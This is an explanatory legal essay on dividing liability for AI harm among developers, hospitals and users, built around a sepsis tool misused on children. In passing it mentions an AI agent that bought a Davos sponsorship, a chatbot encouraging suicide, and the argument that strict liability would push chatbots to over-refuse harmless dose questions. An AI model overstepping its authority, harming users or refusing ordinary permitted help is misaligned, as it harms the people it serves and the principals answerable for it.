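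Congress has not passed a general law on who pays for harm from AI. Several proposals would make developers easier to sue.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim. Developers would be liable for defective design, inadequate warnings and broken express promises. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it contrary to its intended use. The misuse condition goes further than Article 25 of the EU AI Act, and might cover a hospital that knowingly used a tool designed for adults on children without modifying the software.

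*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would help third parties sue developers for harm caused by AI agents. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two other bills on advanced AI and notes that none of the three would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act would mainly regulate the most advanced models, so its liability clause would matter more for a runaway agent than for a hospital's prediction software.

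### Who has to answer first

| Law | Who answers first | When a deployer answers as a developer | Consequence | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developer for design and instructions, deployer for use | Own brand, substantial modification or a new high-risk purpose | Fines | High-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Developer | Own brand, or substantial modification outside the developer's control | Compensation | Covers new products from December 9, 2026 |
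| Colorado SB 26-189 | Deployer towards the public, developer for documentation | Adapting a system for covered decisions and supplying it to others | Penalties, and divided fault in discrimination suits | Starts January 1, 2027, with enforcement on hold |
| California AB 316 | No order set | No rule | Removes one defence | In force |
| AI LEAD Act | Developer | Substantial modification or intentional misuse | Compensation | Proposal |

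The European approach suits physical injuries better because a victim can start with the company that holds the test data, without first working out whether the hospital or the software was more to blame. Colorado's approach suits hiring and lending better because the employer or bank chooses the criteria and is the only party the applicant has dealt with. Its weakness is that a developer who expects a harmful use but avoids promoting it can owe a rejected applicant nothing.

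A deployer that wants to avoid the developer's duties should keep the developer's name on the system, use it for the stated purpose and get written consent before retraining it. If it needs a new use, it can ask the developer to test the system and extend the instructions. The hospital could have done that for its children's unit. Even a refusal would have been useful, because the hospital would have learned that the developer would not vouch for the tool's use on a six-year-old.

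## Dividing the damages between developer, deployer and user

A court that finds both the developer of the sepsis system and the hospital at fault must decide how much each pays. State law sets the method, and states differ most over what happens when one party cannot pay its share.

### Percentages of fault

Under comparative fault, the jury divides responsibility among the parties by percentage. Jurors consider how careless each party was and how directly its conduct led to the injury, but they have no formula for converting those judgements into percentages. Two juries could hear the same evidence and split the fault between two parties 60–40 and 40–60, and an appeals court would probably uphold both verdicts.

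Most states reduce a victim's award by the victim's share of the fault, and award nothing if that share reaches a threshold of 50% or 51%. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia generally bar anyone who was even 1% at fault, a rule called contributory negligence. These rules make little difference to a six-year-old, because courts expect little care of young children. But if an adult followed a chatbot's medical advice and a jury put 30% of the fault on him for not checking it, he would lose $300,000 of a $1 million award in most states and all of it in Maryland.

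Courts normally add a nurse's share of the fault to her employer's. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the example of *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case in which the jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court treated the employer as 64% at fault. This put the employer above the state's 60% threshold, so it could be required to pay the other defendants' shares of the damages too.

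In many states, jurors can assign part of the fault to someone who is not a defendant, as the *Benavides* jury did when it assigned 67% to the driver. Developers therefore have good reason to blame hospitals and users whom nobody has sued.

### When the developer cannot pay

Suppose the child's losses come to $1 million and the jury puts 60% of the fault on the developer and 40% on the hospital. The developer is bankrupt and uninsured.

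Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the hospital pays $400,000 and the child goes without the other $600,000. Under joint and several liability, her family can collect the full $1 million from the hospital. The hospital then has a right of contribution, meaning a claim against the developer for the $600,000 it paid beyond its own share. That claim is worthless because the developer is bankrupt, so the hospital bears the whole loss.

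If the developer were solvent, it would ultimately pay $600,000 and the hospital $400,000 under either rule. The choice of rule therefore determines who bears the risk that a defendant cannot pay.

Many states have adopted a compromise. Some impose joint and several liability only on a defendant with more than half the fault. California imposes it for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost earnings, but not for pain and suffering. The table assumes that $700,000 of the child's losses are economic.

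| Rule | Hospital pays | Child goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| Joint and several above 50% fault | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| Joint and several for economic losses only | $820,000 | $180,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $1,000,000 | Nothing |

Another approach is to divide the missing share among everyone left, including a victim who was partly at fault. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983), a California court did this in proportion to fault, so the solvent parties' shares of 10% and 40% became 20% and 80%. In the child's case, the child was not at fault and the hospital is the only solvent defendant, so the hospital would again pay everything.

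Joint and several liability is hard on a wealthy defendant with 5% of the fault, who may have to pay all the damages. But it seems fairer for a careless hospital than a blameless child to bear the risk of the developer's bankruptcy, because the hospital chose the developer and could have asked about its finances and insurance before signing.

Indemnity can shift the entire loss to another party, while contribution shifts only the excess over one party's share. The law implies indemnity in a few relationships. For instance, a shop that sells a defective ladder in its original box can usually make the manufacturer repay what the shop owes an injured customer. A hospital that was itself careless normally can't rely on implied indemnity and needs an indemnity clause in its contract.

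### Blame that jurors give to the software

An AI system cannot pay damages, but many people think it deserves some of the blame. Nguyen and colleagues tested where that blame goes when the system cannot be held legally liable. They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and the deletion of business data.

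Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot legally bear fault and asked them to divide it again among the other three. In the last round, participants learned some of the rules on dividing damages and saw a calculator turn their percentages into dollars.

In the first round, 69 of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks (36%) blamed the AI in at least one case. They did so more often when the deploying company had helped cause the harm in the scenario. Participants assigned some fault to the AI in 97 answers, and in the second round they had to assign that fault to other parties.

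Nguyen and colleagues measured this "blame leakage" in two ways. Three participants first assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. If a deployer should answer for its system, its share should rise to 55% when the AI is taken out, while the others stay the same. By that standard, blame leaked to the victim, the user or both in 71 of the 97 answers (73%). However, that count includes people who only scaled up their earlier figures. One of the three participants ended with 12% for the victim, 47% for the deployer and 41% for the user, which leaves the humans' relative blame unchanged. When the researchers counted only shifts beyond such scaling, they found leakage in 26 of 95 answers (27%). Another of the three ended with 25% for the victim, 30% for the deployer and 45% for the user, so taking the AI out reduced the deployer's share of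 the blame.

The 27% figure is safer to rely on because the 73% figure assumes that the deployer should absorb the AI's share, which is contested. Even the lower figure could cost victims money. Each percentage point shifted to the victim reduces the award, and under several liability the victim may be unable to collect damages for a point shifted to a user without savings.

The last round tested whether people adjust their findings to avoid a harsh rule, such as one that gives nothing to a victim who is 50% at fault. Only 10 of 258 answers (3.9%) crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) from participants who had learned rules without thresholds. A few changes look deliberate. For example, one participant cut a victim's fault from 50% to 49% and otherwise repeated the same explanation.

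Nguyen and colleagues argue from this that legislators could make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable without tempting juries to invent fault. The evidence is too limited to be very reassuring. For one of the rules, the effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 1 percentage point to a rise of 15. The participants read a short description and decided alone, and nobody told them which party could afford to pay. The study also treated the developer and the deployer as one company, so it did not test how jurors would divide blame between a software company and a hospital.

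### Which precaution is worth its cost

A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the harm it prevents, as under the risk-utility test. When two parties can each take precautions, the value of one party's precautions depends on which ones the other has already taken.

Suppose running the sepsis tool on children causes expected harm of $50,000 a year at each hospital. An age limit in the software would prevent 80% of the harm. It would cost $200 per hospital, because the developer writes it once for all its customers. Local validation would cost each hospital $30,000 and prevent 90% of whatever harm remained.

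| Precautions | Cost | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Age limit | $200 | $10,000 | $10,200 |
| Local validation | $30,000 | $5,000 | $35,000 |
| Both | $30,200 | $1,000 | $31,200 |

The age limit is worth adding, since it costs $200 and saves $40,000. With the limit in place, validation would cost $30,000 and save only $9,000, so it is not worth doing. Even a perfect test could save no more than the remaining $10,000.

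The result changes when the developer cannot build such a limit, for example because patients change in ways that don't appear in the software's inputs. Validation then costs $30,000 and saves $45,000, so a reasonable hospital would do it.

A court that considered only validation would find it worthwhile and might expect it of every hospital. For 300 hospitals that would cost $9 million a year, whereas the age limit would cost $60,000 and prevent nearly as much harm. This is a good reason to assign most of the responsibility to the developer when a cheap limit was available.

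The developer's failure does not excuse a hospital that knows the limit is missing. For the hospital, the harm is still $50,000 and validation is worth its cost. The hospital could also leave the tool off in the children's unit, giving up only the tool's benefit there. Under comparative fault, a jury can find that each party skipped a precaution it should have taken.

### Whether a doctor's liability changes the design

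If only hospitals and doctors are liable, a developer has a financial reason to add the age limit only if its customers would otherwise use the product less or pay less for it. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) analyses this link mathematically. Its model covers only liability for discrimination, not malpractice. It reflects a 2024 federal rule that bars health-care providers who receive federal money from discriminating through their decision tools on grounds including race, sex and age.

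In the model, a company chooses how accurate its AI will be for two groups of patients, and accuracy costs more for the disadvantaged group. A doctor who knows both accuracy figures then decides when to consult the AI and whether to follow it. She faces a penalty if the AI is less accurate for the disadvantaged group and she follows a wrong recommendation for a patient in that group.

A simplified case shows how the penalty can discourage good decisions. There are two treatments, and the doctor thinks there is a 60% chance that the first is right. The AI, which is 75% accurate for this patient's group, recommends the second. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the second is right becomes

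(0.4 × 0.75) ÷ [(0.4 × 0.75) + (0.6 × 0.25)] = 2/3.

Let b be the value of the right treatment and ℓ the penalty. Following the AI is worth (2/3)b − (1/3)ℓ to the doctor, and ignoring it is worth (1/3)b. So she does better to ignore the AI whenever ℓ is larger than b, even though its recommendation is twice as likely to be right as her own first choice.

Luan and colleagues find that, as the penalty rises from a low level, the doctor uses the AI less for disadvantaged patients. As the penalty rises further, the company invests more in accuracy for that group, and eventually switches to a design that is equally accurate for both groups. The doctor then uses the AI more for disadvantaged patients again. A legal requirement of equal accuracy can still leave both groups worse off, because the company may meet it mostly by letting accuracy fall for the advantaged group.

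Liability at the point of use can also affect the developer, but a moderate amount may deprive patients of a helpful tool without improving it. Enforcement of the federal rule may now be at that moderate level because, as Luan and colleagues note, a 2025 executive order told agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against policies that unintentionally disadvantage a group.

The model contains no data on real doctors, and it probably exaggerates how far they would avoid AI, because malpractice law can also penalise a doctor who ignores good advice. It assumes that the doctor knows how accurate the tool is for each group, but the hospital in the sepsis case had no figures for children. A buyer who cannot judge a product's quality puts little pressure on the developer to improve it, which is a reason to let the child sue the developer directly.

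### Whether the developer should pay without fault

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* defends negligence as the main basis for holding developers of general-purpose models liable. Its central argument is that strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm its model causes, although much of the benefit goes to other people. For example, if a developer must pay whenever someone uses its chatbot's answers about safe doses of a common medicine to hurt themselves, it will make the chatbot refuse such questions far too often. Negligence brings the developer's interests closer to the public's, because the developer pays only when giving the answer was unreasonable.

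Ramakrishnan also describes a university that licenses a model and carelessly retrains it to diagnose rare diseases. The university should pay for a resulting misdiagnosis, but making the original developer pay too would discourage it from licensing models to hospitals and researchers.

Some supporters of strict liability would address the lost benefits with subsidies. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change the developer's reasons for blocking a particular answer, and that no government is likely to run a scheme detailed enough to change them.

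Proving carelessness in a negligence case is expensive, so Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer it from an obvious malfunction alone, such as a chatbot encouraging suicide. Negligence law also seldom covers purely financial losses, such as the cost of the Davos sponsorship that an AI agent bought. The article proposes extending developers' duties to cases where the agent's actions would have been a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person had done them.

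The case for strict liability is strongest for victims who could not have protected themselves. Under negligence, a child whom the tool misses gets nothing if everyone took reasonable care. A strictly liable developer would have to pay her, so it would look for any precaution that costs less than the harm, including some a court would never have thought to require.

Strict liability can fail to deter a developer that couldn't pay for the damage. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer choosing between a release with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage and a more profitable one with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. If the developer is worth less than $1 trillion, strict liability would bankrupt it in either disaster, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence it does have a reason, because it might owe nothing if it took reasonable care.

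These arguments support a negligence rule more strongly for general-purpose models than for the sepsis tool. Ramakrishnan accepts that the developer of a narrow model has far fewer uses to foresee. The sepsis tool's developer also sells to identifiable hospitals that pay for the benefits, so it can include expected damages in the price. Damages from one hospital's sepsis cases will not bankrupt a well-insured company.

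### People who chose the AI and people who did not

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, asks whether the injured person chose to rely on the AI, as a client does when replacing a lawyer with an AI tool. A cyclist hit by a partly automated car made no such choice, nor did a patient whose doctor used AI to read a scan without mentioning it.

People who choose to rely on AI can protect themselves by checking its output or using it for less important tasks. Herbosch would therefore reduce their claims against the developer to reflect their own carelessness, and would expect more care from them the more the developer had told them. For complex systems, which even an informed customer cannot fully understand, Herbosch thinks strict liability for the developer is probably appropriate.

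Outsiders usually cannot protect themselves, so leaving the loss with them creates no useful incentive. Herbosch would let them claim against both the developer and the deployer. The deployer's responsibility would grow with its knowledge of the system's limits, but it would not be strictly liable. Herbosch suggests that insurance schemes or public subsidies could cover part of the cost where society gains from a system in ways that neither company can charge for.

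This fits the sepsis case well. The child never chose the tool, so she could sue the developer or the hospital, and how they split the damages would depend largely on what the developer had told the hospital. The distinction is harder to apply to Adam Raine, who chose to use ChatGPT but was 16 and allegedly in no state to judge its risks. A nurse isn't really a willing user either if her employer requires her to work with the tool. A person's choice to use a tool should reduce their claim only if they had the information and freedom to act differently.

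### Starting with the deployer or the whole enterprise

Under a deployer-first rule, the hospital would pay the child and then recover what it could from the developer. Nguyen and colleagues present an argument for this rule but don't fully endorse it. Employers are liable for their employees' careless acts, so if a company could escape liability by replacing a worker with an AI agent, it would have an incentive to do so. The rule is also simple for victims, who know which hospital treated them but may never have heard of the developer.

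The comparison with employees works well for an agent that answers customers or books travel. It is less helpful for a prediction tool, because a court would have to decide what it means for a risk score to be careless. A small clinic would also have to pay for weaknesses in software it could not inspect, and might not be able to recover the money if its contract limited the developer's liability.

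Sundholm, in *Navigating the Frontiers of MedTech*, would instead treat the developer, hospital and doctor as a common enterprise, in which each member is jointly and severally liable for what the group did. American courts have applied this idea to companies that worked together to deceive consumers, as in *FTC v. Tax Club*. The law professor David Vladeck proposed extending it to the companies behind a self-driving car when nobody can establish which one was at fault.

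Sundholm adapts the proposal for medical AI that keeps learning and whose reasoning people cannot follow. The members would be liable only if the enterprise as a whole fell below the standard of care, and the court would have to divide the cost proportionally among them. Sundholm fears that without that requirement, large health systems would use their bargaining power to push the cost onto smaller developers and clinicians.

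The proposal's advantage is that a patient would not lose a case just because the developer and the hospital blamed each other. A court could ask whether a developer and a hospital that shared what they knew would have used a tool designed for adults on children without testing it, and the answer is clearly no. But the proposal postpones the difficult question of how to divide the loss. Sundholm suggests that a panel of experts could advise on this, but concedes that the panel would face the same difficulties that made fault hard to determine.

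Courts do not really need the doctrine in the sepsis case, because documents and witnesses can establish who knew about the age limit and who switched the tool on, even if the tool's reasoning is opaque. Joint and several liability would protect the child just as well, and courts already know how to apply it. Sundholm's approach would be more useful where a model was trained on data from several hospitals and nobody can trace the error to any one of them.

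### How contracts and insurance move the loss

The contract between the developer and the hospital can change who bears the loss after the child has been paid. Suppose the developer is solvent this time, the hospital pays $120,000 a year for the tool, and the contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fees. The family collects the full $1 million from the hospital, which would normally be entitled to recover $600,000 from the developer. If the limit covers contribution claims, the hospital recovers only $120,000 and bears 88% of the loss, although the jury assigned it 40% of the fault.

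An indemnity clause could shift the rest to the hospital. If the hospital had promised to cover any claim by a patient against the developer, the hospital could end up paying the entire $1 million. Courts generally demand very clear wording before they let a company pass on the cost of its own negligence, and many refuse to enforce a liability cap after gross negligence. An ordinary failure to add an age limit might not count as gross negligence.

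Such limits are common in AI contracts. TermScout, a contract analysis company, reported in 2025 that 88% of AI vendors' contracts capped the vendor's liability, compared with 81% of software contracts generally. Only 38% of the AI contracts capped the customer's liability. These figures come from TermScout's own database and are not specific to medicine, so they are only a rough guide to what hospitals sign. OpenAI's business terms in 2025 limited its liability to the fees the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. Its consumer terms set the limit at the greater of that amount or $100, though such a term would do little to limit a personal injury claim.

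Nguyen and colleagues expect developers and deployers to negotiate a sensible division of damages because both are usually companies. Sundholm's doubts about bargaining power seem more realistic for a small clinic, which is likely to get the vendor's standard terms. A large hospital group could accept the liability cap for ordinary business losses but insist on a higher limit for injuries to patients, backed by proof of insurance.

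That insurance is becoming less certain. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. These may not apply to a tool that only predicts sepsis. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion, for almost any use of AI, for some of its professional and management policies. In 2025, however, some insurers at Lloyd's of London began to offer cover, developed with the company Armilla, for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected.

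An exclusion in a developer's insurance policy can leave the developer unable to pay damages that the policy would otherwise have covered. The hospital would then have to pay the developer's share under joint and several liability, while the child would go without that money under several liability. A hospital that checks a vendor's insurance should therefore read the exclusions as well as the policy limit.

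### Three versions of the sepsis case

A court can divide fault mostly by comparing how able each party was to foresee, prevent, warn about and notice the failure. Ability to pay should not affect the percentages, and judges usually keep evidence of a defendant's wealth from the jurors who set them. Ability to pay does matter when legislators choose between several liability and joint and several liability.

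| | Silent limit | Clear limit ignored | Drift after years of proper use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could foresee the failure | Mainly the developer | Both | Both in general, the hospital for its own changes |
| Who could prevent it | Developer, with an age limit | Hospital, by leaving the tool off, or developer, with an age limit | Hospital, by checking outcomes, or developer, by retraining |
| Who could warn | Developer | Hospital could warn the nurse | Developer, if other customers had reported failures |
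| Who could see it happening | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital |

Suppose the developer tested the tool only on adults and told nobody. It knew about this limit and could have fixed the problem for $200 per hospital. The hospital still switched the tool on for a new group of patients without asking whether anyone had tested it on them. It would be reasonable to assign about 80% of the damages to the developer and 20% to the hospital. The hospital's share should be smaller if a salesperson had said that the tool worked for every patient.

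Suppose an AI tool's manual and contract both stated that nobody had validated it in patients under 18. A hospital's committee read this and switched the tool on anyway, without testing it or telling the nurses. The hospital should bear most of the loss, perhaps 70%. The developer should still bear a share because it expected hospitals to make this mistake and left out a cheap safeguard.

In either version, a jury might put 10% or 15% of the fault on the nurse if the child was plainly very ill, and the hospital would normally pay that share.

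In the version with drift, the hospital has used the tool correctly on its adult ward for three years while its patients and equipment changed. The tool now misses many more cases, including that of a 78-year-old man who loses a kidney. An age limit would not have helped, and validation is worth its cost. The hospital bears most of the fault if the developer recommended quarterly checks against patients' outcomes and the hospital stopped doing them. The developer bears most of it if other hospitals had reported the same decline and it warned nobody, or if its own update caused the decline.

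The hospital may also have done every check on time, with the decline beginning just after the latest one. In that case, neither the hospital nor the developer might have been careless. If neither was, the patient would bear the whole loss under negligence. Under strict liability the developer might have to pay, but only if the court accepted that a tool can become defective because the patients it is used on have changed.
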